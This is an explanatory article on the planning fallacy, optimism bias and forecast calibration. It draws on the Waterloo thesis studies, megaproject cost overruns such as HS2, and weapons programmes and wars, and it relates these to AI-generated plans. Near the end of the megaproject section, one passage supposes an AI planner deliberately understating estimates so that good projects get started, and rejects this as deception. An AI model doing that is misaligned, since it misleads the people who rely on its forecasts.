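# Calibration and optimism bias in AI-generated plans and timelines

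## What are the planning fallacy, optimism bias and calibration?

The planning fallacy is the tendency to predict that a task will take less time or money than similar tasks took in the past, even when the forecaster knows that record. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky named it in the 1970s. Optimism bias is broader and covers any systematic tendency to expect favourable outcomes. In a review of common biases in project delivery, the Behavioural Insights Team (2018) treats the planning fallacy as a variant of optimism bias. A forecaster is well calibrated when events they rate 80% likely happen about 80% of the time. All three ideas come from the study of human judgement, but they now matter for language models too, because people use these models to write schedules and budgets, and AI agents (models that carry out a task over many steps with tools) forecast their own work.

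Buehler, Griffin and Ross (1994) made a much-cited measurement of the planning fallacy in *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"*. They telephoned 37 psychology students at the University of Waterloo in Canada who were close to finishing an honours thesis, and asked each one for an accurate prediction of the submission date. They also asked what the date would be if everything went as well as possible, and if everything went as poorly as possible. The course coordinator noted when each thesis arrived.

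| Prediction | Average predicted time | Average actual time | Average miss, early or late | Students who finished by then |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best guess | 33.9 days | 55.5 days | 22.6 days | 29.7% |
| Best case | 27.4 days | 55.5 days | 28.2 days | 10.8% |
| Worst case | 48.6 days | 55.5 days | 23.2 days | 48.7% |

On average, the theses took about 1.6 times as long as the students' best guesses, and fewer than half of the students met even their worst-case date. The averages leave out four students who had still not submitted two semesters later, so if anything they understate the delay. Students who predicted longer times still tended to take longer, with a correlation of 0.77 between predicted and actual times.

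Buehler and colleagues tested whether the students were only voicing a hope or trying to look good. They asked 104 other students to forecast how long everyday jobs, such as writing an essay or fixing a bicycle, would take. They told some of these students in advance that they would compare the forecasts with the results, and those students were just as optimistic as the rest. Across the whole group, school projects took 10.7 days against a forecast of 5.8.

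### The inside view and the outside view

Kahneman and Tversky (1977), in *Intuitive Prediction*, the report version of their 1979 paper, traced the error to the kind of information forecasters use. Singular information describes the case at hand, such as a new novel's author, style and plot. Distributional information describes how similar cases turned out, such as how many copies novels usually sell. People who plan a project tend to use singular information alone. They estimate each step and add up the estimates. Kahneman and Tversky called this an internal approach, and Kahneman and Lovallo (1993), in *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts*, called it the inside view. A planner who takes the outside view ignores the steps and starts by asking how long such projects usually last.

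Inside-view estimates are too low partly because small risks add up. A building opens on time only if no delivery is late, no one strikes and the weather is good. Each disturbance is unlikely, so a planner who considers them one at a time can reasonably dismiss every one. But if there are twenty independent disturbances, each with a 5% chance, the probability that at least one occurs is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. People are poor at judging this combined risk by intuition. Adding a safety margin rarely fixes the problem, according to Kahneman and Tversky, because the planner adjusts upwards from the first estimate and stops too close to it. Knowing a project closely makes the estimate worse, because the project then seems unlike any other.

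To look for this process directly, the Waterloo researchers asked 78 students to think aloud while they predicted when they would finish a school project. On average, 71% of a student's remarks were about plans for the work ahead, 3% were about things that might go wrong, and 7% were about past experience, nearly all of it past successes.

Reminding people of the past did not help much by itself. In a further experiment, Buehler and colleagues gave 123 students a computer assignment that took about an hour and was due in one or two weeks. One group made its forecasts straight away and finished an average of 1.3 days later than predicted. A second group first described how close to the deadline they usually finished such work, and still finished 1.0 day later than predicted. A third group described their usual record and then had to use it to write a plausible story in which they finished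 this assignment at their usual time. Their average error was 0.1 days, and 60% of them finished by the date they predicted, compared with 29% of the first group.

That looks like a cure, but the average miss hardly moved: 1.8 days in the first group and 1.9 in the third. The exercise had made some students too pessimistic, enough to balance those who remained too optimistic. The same study offers a reason why experience teaches so little. Students who finished late described the cause as temporary and peculiar to that assignment more often than students who finished on time did. If last month's delay was a one-off, it has no bearing on next month's plan. (Perhaps some of the late students really did have unusual bad luck, as the researchers concede.)

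Other explanations appeal to motives. Brunnermeier and colleagues (2008), in *An Economic Model of the Planning Fallacy*, propose that people enjoy expecting an easy task, and that this pleasure outweighs the average harm from planning badly. In the experiments they review, paying people for accurate predictions reduced the fallacy, and paying them to finish quickly made it worse. This fits their theory but does not rule out the inside view, since people with money at stake may also check more carefully how long similar tasks took. Jarrett (2005), in *Is your time always running out?*, describes studies in which people made more optimistic estimates after discussing a task as a group than they had made alone. In one study, this happened even though participants knew how long the same puzzle had taken other groups.

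Lovallo and Kahneman (2003), in *Delusions of Success*, extended the planning fallacy from completion times to business decisions. In their account, the fallacy includes underestimating costs and risks as well as time, and executives also exaggerate benefits. Flyvbjerg (2013), in a comment also titled *Delusions of Success*, praised this account but added that some planners deliberately falsify their forecasts, which is known as strategic misrepresentation.

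*Backward planning*, a later study of task predictions, distinguishes the general tendency to underestimate from the planning fallacy, in which people underestimate even though they realise that similar tasks have taken longer. A planner who bases an estimate on how long similar tasks took and then meets an unprecedented delay has underestimated without committing the fallacy. A list of forecasts and outcomes can therefore show that a language model underestimates, but showing that it commits the planning fallacy also requires evidence that the model knew how long similar tasks had taken and still predicted less time.

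### When someone else does the work

All the forecasters so far were predicting their own work. In their last experiment, Buehler and colleagues gave each of 123 observers the details of one student from the first group in the computer-assignment experiment, including the deadline and the student's own forecast. Some observers also read the student's plans, some read how early or late the student usually finished, and some read both.

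The students had predicted 5.5 days and taken 6.8, so their predictions were 1.3 days too short. The observers predicted 8.5 days, which was 1.7 days too long, and they were no more accurate overall. In their notes, almost half of the observers mentioned the student's past record, compared with 2.4% of the students, and the observers mentioned possible obstacles about four times as often. This may explain why they overestimated, but the past record cannot be the whole explanation, because observers who saw only the plans still predicted 8.0 days.

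Observers are not inherently pessimistic, though. The students remembered finishing similar assignments about a day before the deadline but finished this one well ahead of it, so anyone who relied on their past record would have guessed too late. Buehler and colleagues expect observers to guess too early when a task takes longer than earlier ones did.

A model that plans someone else's work resembles the observers in that it will not do the work and has no past lateness of its own to explain away. On that analogy, its schedules should be too long. But the observers were judging a finished forecast, whereas a person who asks a model for a project plan often supplies only a description of the task, with no record of earlier ones. The model then writes out the steps by which the work will succeed, as the students did when they went wrong. The human experiments therefore support both analogies,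 and only a comparison of models' estimates with actual outcomes can show which is better.

### Four properties of an estimate

Such a comparison has to distinguish four properties, because an estimate can be good in one and poor in another. Bias is the average direction of the error. The typical miss is the average size of the error, regardless of direction. Ranking is whether tasks with longer forecasts take longer. Calibration is whether stated probabilities or ranges match how often they prove right. The thesis students had a large bias and a large typical miss, but those who forecast longer times tended to take longer.

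In a hypothetical example, five tasks have forecasts of 2, 4, 5, 8 and 10 days. The overrun ratio is a task's actual time divided by its forecast, so a ratio above 1 means the forecast was too low.

| Forecast (days) | Actual (days) | Overrun ratio | Natural log of the ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 1.50 | 0.405 |
| 4 | 4 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 5 | 9 | 1.80 | 0.588 |
| 8 | 6 | 0.75 | −0.288 |
| 10 | 20 | 2.00 | 0.693 |

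The average of the logs measures the bias. It is 0.280, which converts back to a ratio of e^0.280, or about 1.32. This is the geometric mean of the ratios, and it means that a task typically took about 32% longer than forecast. The average of the logs' absolute values measures the size of the typical miss. It is 0.395, so a typical forecast was too high or too low by a factor of about 1.48.

Averaging the ratio of actual to forecast time on a log scale treats doubling and halving as equal and opposite errors. If one task takes twice its forecast time and another takes half, the ordinary average of 2 and 0.5 is 1.25, which looks like a 25% overrun. Dividing forecast time by actual time also gives an average of 1.25, but this looks like forecasts that were 25% too high, which contradicts the first result. On a log scale the two errors cancel, so the average ratio is 1 in both cases.

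The five forecasts add up to 29 days and the actual times to 42, an overrun of 45%. This is higher than the 32% because long tasks count for more in a total, and the last task alone ran 10 days over. The 45% matters more to someone paying for all five tasks, while the 32% and the typical miss are better guides to how far to trust the next forecast.

Ranking depends only on the order of the forecasts. Five tasks make ten pairs, and the forecasts put nine of them in the right order, reversing only the 5-day and 8-day tasks. Multiplying every forecast by 1.32 removes the bias and leaves the ranking unchanged. But the typical miss falls only from 1.48 to about 1.40, because a single multiplier changes every forecast by the same proportion, regardless of which tasks will run late. The same limit applied to the students who wrote stories about their own past.

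Measuring calibration requires knowing how sure the forecaster was, which the table doesn't show. Planners often express this as a P50 or a P80, the value that the outcome has a 50% or 80% chance of not exceeding. Two of the five tasks finished within their forecasts, which is as close to half as five tasks allow and so is consistent with P50 forecasts. The same result would look poor for P80 forecasts, though five tasks are too few to prove much. For forecasts given as ranges, the test is coverage, the share of actual outcomes that fall inside the range. If the planner had given ranges from half the forecast to one and a half times the forecast, three of the five outcomes would have fallen inside (one of them exactly on the edge), for a coverage of 60%.

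People's ranges for unknown quantities are usually too narrow. Kahneman and Tversky cite a review of studies in which people gave ranges they thought 98% likely to contain the true value. The true value typically fell outside the range more than 25% of the time, rather than the expected 2%. Weather forecasters were an exception. Their ranges for the next day's temperature contained the actual temperature about as often as they should have. Kahneman and Tversky attribute this to repetition and prompt feedback, which few planners of large projects get. The Waterloo students were also overconfident about single dates. On average, they were 74% certain of meeting their forecasts for school projects, but they met 37% of them.

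### Three things a model may have to estimate

An agent that forecasts its own runtime is like the thesis student, because both are predicting how long their own work will take. The agent's forecast is easy to check because software can log the duration and cost of every run.

A forecaster predicting how long people will take has to know whether the question is about hours of effort or the completion date. The Waterloo computer assignment took about an hour of work, but students finished it after 4.3 days on average when they had a one-week deadline and after 9.1 days when they had a two-week deadline. A model could estimate the hours of work perfectly and still be far off on the completion date.

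Good estimates for the parts of a project, including each person's work, approvals, deliveries and waiting, do not guarantee a good estimate for the whole. Suppose a launch needs five teams to finish, and all five give the same well-calibrated P50 date, meaning each has a 50% chance of finishing by then. If their delays are independent, the chance that all five are ready by that date is 0.5⁵, or about 3%.

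## How far do megaprojects overrun, and why?

The people who plan railways and power stations err in the same direction as the Waterloo students did with their own small tasks, even though the planners have professional training and decades of earlier projects to learn from. Flyvbjerg, Holm and Buhl (2002), in *Underestimating Costs in Public Works Projects*, compared estimated with actual construction costs for 258 railways, bridges, tunnels and roads in 20 countries. They took the estimate from the budget at the time of the decision to build, or the nearest available figure, and removed inflation. Costs exceeded the estimate in 86% of projects. The average overrun was 45% for rail, 34% for bridges and tunnels, 20% for roads and 28% overall. Overruns did not shrink over the 70 years the projects spanned.

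Bent Flyvbjerg, who led that study, has since built a much larger database covering many other kinds of project. It held more than 16,000 projects when The Economist's *Why do big projects go wrong* (2023) described it. Flyvbjerg and the journalist Dan Gardner wrote for the Next Big Idea Club that nearly 48% of the projects finished on budget, 8.5% finished on budget and on time, and 0.5% also delivered the expected benefits. The Project Management Institute's *What 22,000 Projects Reveal About Success and Failure* (2026) gives similar shares of 50%, 8% and 0.5% for the enlarged database.

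These figures are hard for outsiders to check because the database is not freely accessible. It measures benefits by first-year use, such as passenger numbers, so a railway that gains passengers slowly can count as a failure. The share of projects on budget also depends on which types are included. *The Oxford Olympics Study 2024* (2024) lists cost overruns by type for about 11,700 of the projects, and pooling the types gives 48% on budget again. But 46% of those projects are IT systems, which meet their budgets more often than most other types. Without them, the share falls to about 39%.

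### Why the average misleads

Some of the types in that study appear below. The overruns exclude inflation.

| Project type | Projects | Mean cost overrun | On or under budget | More than 50% over budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olympic Games | 23 | 159% | 0% | 78% |
| Nuclear power | 196 | 120% | 3% | 55% |
| IT | 5,403 | 73% | 59% | 18% |
| Dams | 334 | 71% | 26% | 35% |
| Rail | 540 | 34% | 29% | 25% |
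| Roads | 2,250 | 16% | 42% | 9% |
| Wind power | 82 | 13% | 45% | 7% |
| Solar power | 41 | 1% | 61% | 0% |

IT projects and dams have almost the same mean overrun, but their overruns are distributed differently. Most dams go over budget, and a third do so by more than 50%. Most IT projects meet their budgets, but according to strategy+business' *Why do large projects go over budget*, the 18% that overran by more than 50% did so by an average of 447%.

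Suppose a company runs 100 IT projects that follow this pattern, each with a budget of £1 million. The worst 18 together overspend by about £80 million. The total overspend is only £73 million, so the other 82 must have come in about 9% under budget on average. The mean overrun of 73% is useful to someone who has to fund all 100 projects, but it is a poor forecast for a single project because it is far too high for most of them and far too low for the rest.

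In a small sample, a single case can move the mean a long way. The 1976 Montreal Olympics overran by 720%, and without Montreal the mean for the Games would drop from 159% to about 134%. The median, which one extreme case barely affects, is 118%. Flyvbjerg and colleagues found earlier that the best-fitting distribution for Olympic overruns has an infinite mean. This means the average of past Games never settles, because one extreme overrun in the future could outweigh all the earlier ones.

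Schedules slip as well. *Should we build more large dams* (2014) found that eight in ten large dams finished late and that schedule estimates had not improved over time.

### One railway and its estimates

High Speed 2 (HS2) is a railway under construction between London and Birmingham that was originally planned to continue to Manchester and Leeds. The government first expected the full network to cost £37.5 billion in 2009 prices, according to the Institute for Government's *HS2*. Between 2011 and 2013 the estimate rose by £12.6 billion, of which £7.5 billion was for trains that nobody had costed before. The 2015 budget was £55.7 billion in 2015 prices, according to a parliamentary answer published by Parallel Parliament. The National Audit Office's *High Speed Two* (2020) reported that by December 2019 the likely cost was between £65 billion and £88 billion in the same prices.

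The government cancelled the railway beyond Birmingham in 2023, so the fairest comparison covers only the first phase. The budgets for that phase come from another answer on Parallel Parliament and from transport minister Stephenson's *High Speed 2 Railway Line* (2020). The later estimates come from Construction Briefing's *HS2 project costs soar up to £66.6bn*, Hendy's *High Speed 2 Line* (2025) and the National Audit Office's *High Speed Two reset* (2026).

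| Date | London to Birmingham | Price level |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2020 | £27.2 billion | 2015 |
| April 2020 | £44.6 billion | 2019 |
| January 2024 | £49–56.6 billion | 2019 |
| June 2024 | up to £61.8 billion, without Euston station | 2019 |
| May 2026 | £70.9–82.2 billion | 2019 |

In 2020 the government expected the full line to open between 2031 and 2036. It now expects an opening between 2040 and 2043.

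With past spending in cash and future work in 2025 prices, the latest range is £87.7 billion to £102.7 billion. HS2 Ltd, the state-owned company that is building the line, aims for £93.2 billion, which is £48.6 billion more than the 2020 budget. The company has divided this increase into four parts:

| Cause | Share | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Inflation | 34% | £16.5 billion |
| Underestimated time and cost | 32% | £15.6 billion |
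| Inefficient work | 23% | £11.2 billion |
| Changed scope | 11% | £5.3 billion |

HS2 Ltd uses "changed scope" to mean necessary works that the original plan had missed, rather than requests for a better railway. This is a kind of estimating error, like the missing trains in 2011. Missed works and underestimation together make up about 65% of the increase, excluding inflation. If builders of earlier railways were just as inefficient, some of the inefficiency is also estimating error, because the estimate should have allowed for it.

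The National Audit Office has not audited this breakdown, and the company's new managers have some interest in blaming the old estimates. But the previous chairman gave MPs a similar account in January 2024, saying that the first budget had been too low and also blaming scope changes, poor delivery and inflation (Railnews, 2024). The schedule offers a further check. In May 2026 the transport secretary reported that civil engineering was at least four years behind schedule and that planners had underestimated the time needed for testing by another three years (Alexander, 2026, *HS2 6-monthly report to Parliament*). Slow building may account for the first delay, but the testing hasn't happened yet, so the three years are purely a correction to the forecast.

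### Honest error, optimism or deception?

Flyvbjerg and colleagues reported in 2002 that 86% of the projects in their sample cost more than estimated, and that actual costs were 28% above the estimates on average. They argued that honest mistakes should fall about equally on both sides of the true cost. This is too strict, because a cost can triple but cannot fall below zero, so a planner who honestly quotes the single most likely cost will be too low more than half the time. But this effect is too small to explain the overruns they found. If costs followed a lognormal distribution, a common model for quantities that cannot be negative, with the same relative spread as the overruns in the sample, the honest planner would be too low about 62% of the time, and actual costs would be 14% above the estimates on average.

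Optimism bias could explain the rest. Flyvbjerg and colleagues rejected it as the main cause because they thought a whole profession would have learned from 70 years of overruns. The experiments described earlier weaken that argument, since students who finished late tended to blame causes specific to that assignment. Project planners seem to do something similar. Alexander Budzier, an Oxford researcher, told the Project Management Institute that the biggest warning sign of a cost blowout is when people on a project start calling it unique. Railway planners also wait a decade or more to find out how wrong they were, which makes it harder to learn from their mistakes.

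Flyvbjerg and colleagues preferred to explain overruns as strategic misrepresentation by promoters who want their projects approved. Their most direct evidence came from the planning scholar Martin Wachs's interviews with people who had worked on American public transport projects. Planners, engineers and economists told Wachs that they had "cooked" forecasts to satisfy their superiors. One had repeatedly lowered the cost forecasts and raised the passenger forecasts to please a local politician. But the sample was small, and Wachs called most of the evidence circumstantial. Flyvbjerg and colleagues also wrote that they had not given final proof of lying.

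Deception should be most common where promoters compete for money. American cities compete for federal rail grants, while a formula distributes most federal road funding, so road promoters gain less from a low estimate. In North America, the average overrun was 41% for rail and 8% for roads. Europe had a smaller gap, with 34% for rail and 22% for roads. The North American gap is consistent with deception, but tunnels, signals and stations may also be harder to cost than tarmac.

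Two findings from the larger database suggest that political deception does not fully explain overruns. Businesses misjudge costs about as badly as governments do, according to a review of Flyvbjerg and Gardner's book in The Wall Street Journal (2023). This does not rule out misrepresentation, since managers also compete for their company's money. Solar farms also hardly overrun, although their developers want approval and finance just as nuclear developers do. A solar farm repeats one simple unit thousands of times, so there is less to overlook when estimating from its parts.

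The HS2 figures don't show whether the estimators were optimistic or deceptive, because either would lead to low estimates. Determining which would require evidence of what the estimators believed at the time. Civil Service World's *HS2 reset* quotes an official review by the former national security adviser Stephen Lovegrove as finding that costs and risk were "very badly underestimated", which is consistent with either explanation.

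By 2013, in the comment described earlier, Flyvbjerg accepted both explanations. This seems the better reading of the evidence, because optimism explains why people underestimate even when they gain nothing by it, and incentives explain why organisations that could correct the error often don't.

### Choosing the lowest estimate

Projects can overrun even if every estimator is honest and unbiased. Suppose a government is considering ten railways, each of which would really cost £100 million. The estimates are right on average, but they have a standard deviation of £20 million. The lowest of the ten estimates will typically be about £69 million. If the government builds the railway with the lowest estimate, it can expect to overrun by about 45%.

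This effect, often called the winner's curse, would also explain why forecasters never seem to learn. Their estimates for all ten railways were right on average, and the error came from choosing among them, so the forecasters have nothing to correct. Selection should matter most where many proposals compete and estimates are uncertain, which also fits the gap between rail and roads. Nobody can check this explanation directly against the database, because rejected projects have no final cost.

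HS2 is a partial test of whether selection explains overruns. Selection can make the estimate that wins approval too low, but later estimates for the same project should be as likely to fall as to rise. In constant prices, HS2's estimate rose at every revision in the table after 2020. Something other than selection therefore kept the later estimates low, even if selection helped to get the railway approved.

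### Which estimate is the baseline?

The construction researchers Peter Love and Dominic Ahiaga-Dagbui object that the size of an overrun depends on which estimate it is measured from. Engineers have often done little of the design when the decision to build is made. They know much more by the time the contractors sign, and overruns measured from that point are smaller. In their view, much of what Flyvbjerg calls underestimation is the normal growth of a project as its design develops.

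The choice of baseline makes a large difference to the measured overrun. The Suez Canal cost 20 times its earliest estimate but only three times the estimate made in the year before construction began. Even two baselines from the same year can give very different overruns. The low end of HS2's 2026 range, £70.9 billion, is 59% above the 2020 budget of £44.6 billion and 103% above £35 billion, the low end of the government's 2020 range.

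Flyvbjerg and colleagues answered an earlier form of this objection in 2002. They wanted to know whether decision-makers had good information, and an estimate made after the decision could not have informed it. They also thought some growth in scope was a tactic. A promoter can leave out safety works to propose a cheaper project, then add them once construction is under way. They argued that if early estimates merely lacked information, the errors would be random.

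That last argument is weak because an unfinished design is more likely to omit something necessary than to include something useless, so cost estimates based on it will tend to be too low even if nobody cheats. But this error is predictable. Even if forecasters don't know which works are missing, they can look up how much the costs of similar projects grew from the same stage and add an allowance. Love and Ahiaga-Dagbui's objection is therefore stronger against the charge of lying than against the finding that governments approve projects on figures that are too low.

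Some changes to a plan produce a different project. Los Angeles altered its Blue Line light railway during planning to add safer crossings and better pavements. The extra cost is an overrun only if the planners should have foreseen the need, and that can't be determined from a database of first and last cost figures.

### The hiding hand

The economist Albert Hirschman argued in 1967 that underestimating difficulty can be useful, an idea he called the hiding hand. People underestimate the obstacles a project will meet, but they also underestimate their ability to overcome them. If they saw only the obstacles clearly, they would never begin.

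In Flyvbjerg's sample of 2,062 public projects in 104 countries, costs ran over on average and benefits fell short (Conversable Economist, 2021). This is evidence against Hirschman's idea that unexpected benefits make up for unexpected costs, at least for the typical project. A favourite example of that idea is the Sydney Opera House, which cost about 15 times its estimate and became one of the best-known buildings in the world.

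Defenders of the hiding hand, such as the project management scholar Lavagnon Ika, argue that a low estimate can encourage people to start a worthwhile project that they would have avoided had they known more. Flyvbjerg's data cannot settle this, partly because first-year use misses later benefits. A forecast error also doesn't show whether a project was worth building. For example, a project expected to cost £100 million and bring £300 million in benefits is still a good investment if costs rise by half, to £150 million, and benefits fall short by a fifth, at £240 million. Mariani, Cellerino and colleagues, in *The C-BA method*, conclude from the literature that both patterns occur in real projects and that neither accounts for all of them.

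The Department for Transport calculates that if it had known HS2's current costs in 2020, the expected benefit would have been only 30p to 40p for each pound spent. The National Audit Office reports a higher ratio of benefits to costs, 1.5 to 6.4, for finishing the railway now, because that calculation leaves out money already spent and counts the cost of cancelling. The low original cost estimate helped to start a project that looks like a poor investment on today's figures and is now expensive to abandon. Hirschman would be right about HS2 only if its benefits far exceeded the forecasts, and nobody will know that before the 2040s.

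### A planner with no career or contract at stake

Strategic misrepresentation depends on a motive, so a planner that gains nothing from approval should have no reason of its own to understate costs. But the promoter who asks for the plan may have one, and can tell the planner what total would be acceptable or keep asking for new versions until one has a low total.

Selection can cause overruns with any planner whose estimates vary. Someone who asks an unbiased planner for ten designs and builds the one with the lowest cost estimate can still expect an overrun, as in the railway example. Checking the planner's record on all ten would not reveal the problem. The person choosing has to raise the chosen design's estimate, and by more when there were many options or the estimates were very uncertain.

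If the inside view causes optimism bias, even a planner that is indifferent to the result can estimate too low. Brunnermeier and colleagues instead attribute the bias to people's enjoyment of expecting an easy task, an explanation that would predict less bias in a planner that enjoys nothing. Missing scope is a similar problem because a planner cannot estimate the cost of work that nobody has mentioned to it, but it can allow for how much comparable projects grew.

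If the hiding hand argument is right, even a disinterested planner would have a reason to estimate low, because a low estimate might get a good project started. But a planner that deliberately did this would be deceiving the people it works for. It would also need to know in advance which projects would turn out well, and if it knew that, it could forecast their benefits instead.

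## How far do military programmes and campaigns miss their plans?

Armed forces plan purchases, such as a new missile, and operations, such as an invasion. Purchases leave a long public record that looks much like the one for railways and dams. The record for operations is thin because plans are often secret and people can disagree for years about the outcome.

### Buying weapons

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal spending for Congress, reviews the Pentagon's costliest weapon programmes every year. GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026) covers 104 programmes, which together are planned to cost more than $2.4 trillion. Planned costs rose by a total of $51.8 billion for the major programmes that GAO had also assessed a year earlier. Of the 72 with cost data, 46 reported an increase, 16 a decrease and 10 no change. If the previous year's figures had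 been good P50 estimates, increases and decreases should have been about equally common.

These totals combine estimating errors with the effects of decisions to buy more or to cancel. Some of the growth came from a plan to buy more Ford-class aircraft carriers, which is not evidence that anyone misjudged the price of a carrier. Cancellations lower the totals. The M-10 Booker, an armoured vehicle, shows a 62% cost decrease because the Army terminated it after more than seven years of development. That decrease would wrongly count in the estimators' favour if the totals were used to judge their accuracy.

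Studies of individual programmes avoid some of this. In *Is Weapon System Cost Growth Increasing?* (2007), a study for the RAND research institute, Younossi, Arena and colleagues divided each programme's final reported cost estimate by its estimate at an earlier milestone. They found that growth in development costs had stayed high for three decades without significant improvement. As with railways, the overrun is smaller when measured from a later baseline. An earlier RAND study, *Historical Cost Growth of Completed Weapon System Programs* (2006), put average growth in total cost at 46% from the start of full development but 16% from the start of production.

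A few very bad cases also raise the averages. Another RAND study, described in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *F-35, Space Programs Drive Air Force Programs' Cost Growth*, found that the F-35A fighter and three space programmes accounted for 95% of the cost growth in the Air Force's continuing programmes. Costs had hardly grown in programmes from the most recent decade, but those programmes had also had less time to go wrong.

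The often-quoted figure of 12 years is the expected time from a programme's start to its first usable capability, not the length of the delay. GAO found that 43 programmes that had reached this point took 132 months on average, while 17 that had not yet reached it expected to take 149. Slow programmes stay unfinished for longer, and many of the expected dates already include past delays, so the higher figure doesn't show that planners are taking the outside view. The average for unfinished programmes also leaves out six that have not yet set a new date.

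Some of the remaining dates look doubtful too. Eight programmes postponed tests or production decisions during the year but did not push back the official delivery dates that depend on them by a similar amount. The official date for the Columbia-class submarine has slipped by 6 months, but the programme estimates that the first boat is at least 18 months behind its contract schedule.

Shorter deadlines haven't solved the problem. The Pentagon has a fast route that is supposed to take no more than five years, but of the 40 programmes that entered it between 2018 and 2025, 18 started with immature technology. The programme to put new engines on the B-52 bomber began on this route and is now expected to take 14 years to deliver an initial capability.

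GAO's *Weapon Systems Acquisition* (2026) blames incentives as well as methods. Officials have reason to commit money quickly, before another programme gets it, and the budget process makes them secure long-term funding before they know what the military needs. Budget cycles offer a rough test of this explanation. Among 156 completed programmes, those from lean budget periods between 1965 and 1986 had average unit cost growth of 46%, compared with 18% for those from generous periods. Between 1987 and 2009, the figures were 37% and 2%. Strategic misrepresentation and the winner's curse could each explain this pattern, because both should have a stronger effect when programmes compete for scarce money.

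### The Sentinel missile

Sentinel is a nuclear missile system that will replace the 50-year-old Minuteman III. A US law known as Nunn-McCurdy requires the Pentagon to end a programme whose unit cost rises 25% or more above its current baseline, unless a senior official certifies that it meets certain criteria, such as being essential to national security. In January 2024 the Air Force reported that Sentinel had passed this limit. Six months later the Department of Defense certified the programme and estimated its total cost at $140.9 billion. This was 81% more than the September 2020 estimate, which must have been about $78 billion.

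The 81% compares one forecast with another, since almost none of the extra money had been spent. In the Department of Defense's *DOD Press Briefing Announcing Sentinel ICBM Nunn-McCurdy Decision* (2024), Andrew Hunter, the Air Force's head of acquisition, said that all of the growth was still a projection and described the new figure as a 50% confidence estimate, or P50. That estimate also assumes smaller and simpler launch facilities than the earlier plan, so the growth for the original design would have been larger.

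Most of the growth is in the ground systems rather than the missile. William LaPlante, the under secretary who certified the programme, told reporters that in 2020 the Pentagon knew too little about the ground systems to produce a high-quality cost estimate. *Air Force May Buy Land for 120 New Sentinel ICBM Silos* (Hadley, 2026) reports that the Air Force had hoped to reuse much of the Minuteman infrastructure but found it too old or too expensive to upgrade. The Air Force now plans 450 new silos, up to 120 of them on land it would have to buy.

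As with HS2, the first estimate left out necessary work and made too little allowance for it. The $140.9 billion estimate may have the same flaw, because it predates the decision to abandon the old silos. Hunter expected a new baseline within 18 to 24 months, but the programme now aims for December 2026, 29 months after the briefing. Aviation Week's *USAF Sentinel Design Matures And Tests Continue Ahead Of Key Decision* reported in September that the new cost figures were not ready.

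The missile's first flight is now planned for an earlier date, while the test that the term originally referred to has moved later. In February 2026, GAO's *Intercontinental Ballistic Missile Modernization Faces Critical Risks and Opportunities* (2026) gave the first flight as March 2028, about four years later than first planned. By July the Air Force planned to fly in 2027, with the first five flights taking off from a pad above ground. The silo launch that used to count as the first flight has moved to between April and June 2030, according to GAO. Flying early from a pad may well be sensible, because engineers will learn about the missile sooner. But a database that recorded only the date of the "first flight" would show the programme gaining time, even though the silo launch had slipped by another two years. Because of the delays, the Air Force may have to operate Minuteman III until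 2050, 14 years longer than it had intended.

### Iraq in 2003

Weapon programmes have official baselines, but for most wars the public has only scattered remarks by officials. Several forecasts about the US-led invasion of Iraq, however, are specific enough to check.

| Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Length: Defence Secretary Donald Rumsfeld in February 2003 suggested six days or six weeks, and doubted six months | Baghdad fell in three weeks; US troops withdrew after 8 years and 9 months |
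| Cost: White House budget director Mitch Daniels in December 2002 suggested $50–60 billion | About $815 billion by 2014, by the Congressional Research Service's count |
| Troops: a military planning briefing in August 2002 assumed as few as 5,000 US troops in Iraq by December 2006 | More than 130,000 |

The cost was about 14 to 16 times the budget director's forecast, and troop numbers at the end of 2006 were at least 26 times those in the briefing. Few of the railways and dams in the previous section come close to these ratios. The size of the error in Rumsfeld's forecast depends on which event counts as the end of the war. His forecast was accurate for the defeat of the Iraqi army but wrong by a factor of at least 17 for the whole American deployment.

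Better forecasts were available. Lawrence Lindsey, the president's economic adviser, had suggested $100–200 billion, which was closer but still much too low. The economist William Nordhaus published estimates of the wider economic cost ranging from around $100 billion for a short war to more than $1.5 trillion for a long one. General Eric Shinseki, the head of the Army, told senators before the invasion that the occupation would need several hundred thousand soldiers.

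The reply to Shinseki came two days later from Paul Wolfowitz, the deputy defence secretary, who told Congress that the figure was far too high. Wolfowitz found it hard to imagine that keeping the peace would take more troops than winning the war. Peacekeeping in the Balkans had required large forces, but Wolfowitz argued that Iraq had no comparable record of ethnic militias fighting one another. This is a clear example of a planner setting aside the record of earlier cases because the present one seems different. (It was also a reasonable question to ask, since a comparison is only as good as the cases in it.)

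War forecasts can also be too pessimistic. Before the 1991 Gulf War, prominent analysts predicted thousands of American deaths, but fewer than 150 Americans died in combat.

### Iran in 2026

The campaign that the United States and Israel began against Iran on 28 February 2026 is a less useful test. The US defence budget for that year contained no money for the war, so there is no budgeted cost to compare with the actual cost. The forecasts that can be checked were made after the fighting began, and several were too high.

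Reuters (2026) reported the first official figure for the war's cost, $25 billion, at the end of April. Officials later raised it to $29 billion but left out damage to American bases. During the ceasefire, the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, estimated a total of about $40 billion, with a range of $34 billion to $42 billion, in *The War May Be Ending. What Did Epic Fury Cost?* Its estimate includes munitions, lost equipment, base damage and other costs.

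The Iran War Cost Tracker, a public website, had reached $113 billion by assuming that spending would continue at an early Pentagon estimate of $1 billion a day. But the first days were unusually expensive. American forces began with long-range missiles such as the Tomahawk, which costs $2.6 million, and switched to guided bombs at about $100,000 each once they controlled the air. Iranian missile and drone attacks also fell by 80–90%, so defence became cheaper. Officials reportedly told Congress that the first six days cost $11.3 billion. At that rate, the 39 days of active combat would have cost about $73 billion, well above the CSIS total for the whole campaign up to that point.

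Even the damage already done is hard to price, although the damaged buildings can be counted in satellite images. The public policy scholar Linda Bilmes put the repair of 228 damaged structures at American bases at $200–300 billion, at least 20 times the $4–9.4 billion that CSIS estimated for the same number. Bilmes also predicted that the war's total cost would exceed $1 trillion, as Fortune (2026) reported, but that figure covers more than the military's costs, so it cannot be compared directly with $40 billion.

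CSIS also wrote that the costs were "mostly set" and that the shooting war had ended, but fighting resumed on 8 July. The $40 billion estimate therefore covers only the first part of the war. The final cost is unknown, and the forecasts of a much more expensive war may prove more accurate than they now appear.

### Does overconfidence cause wars?

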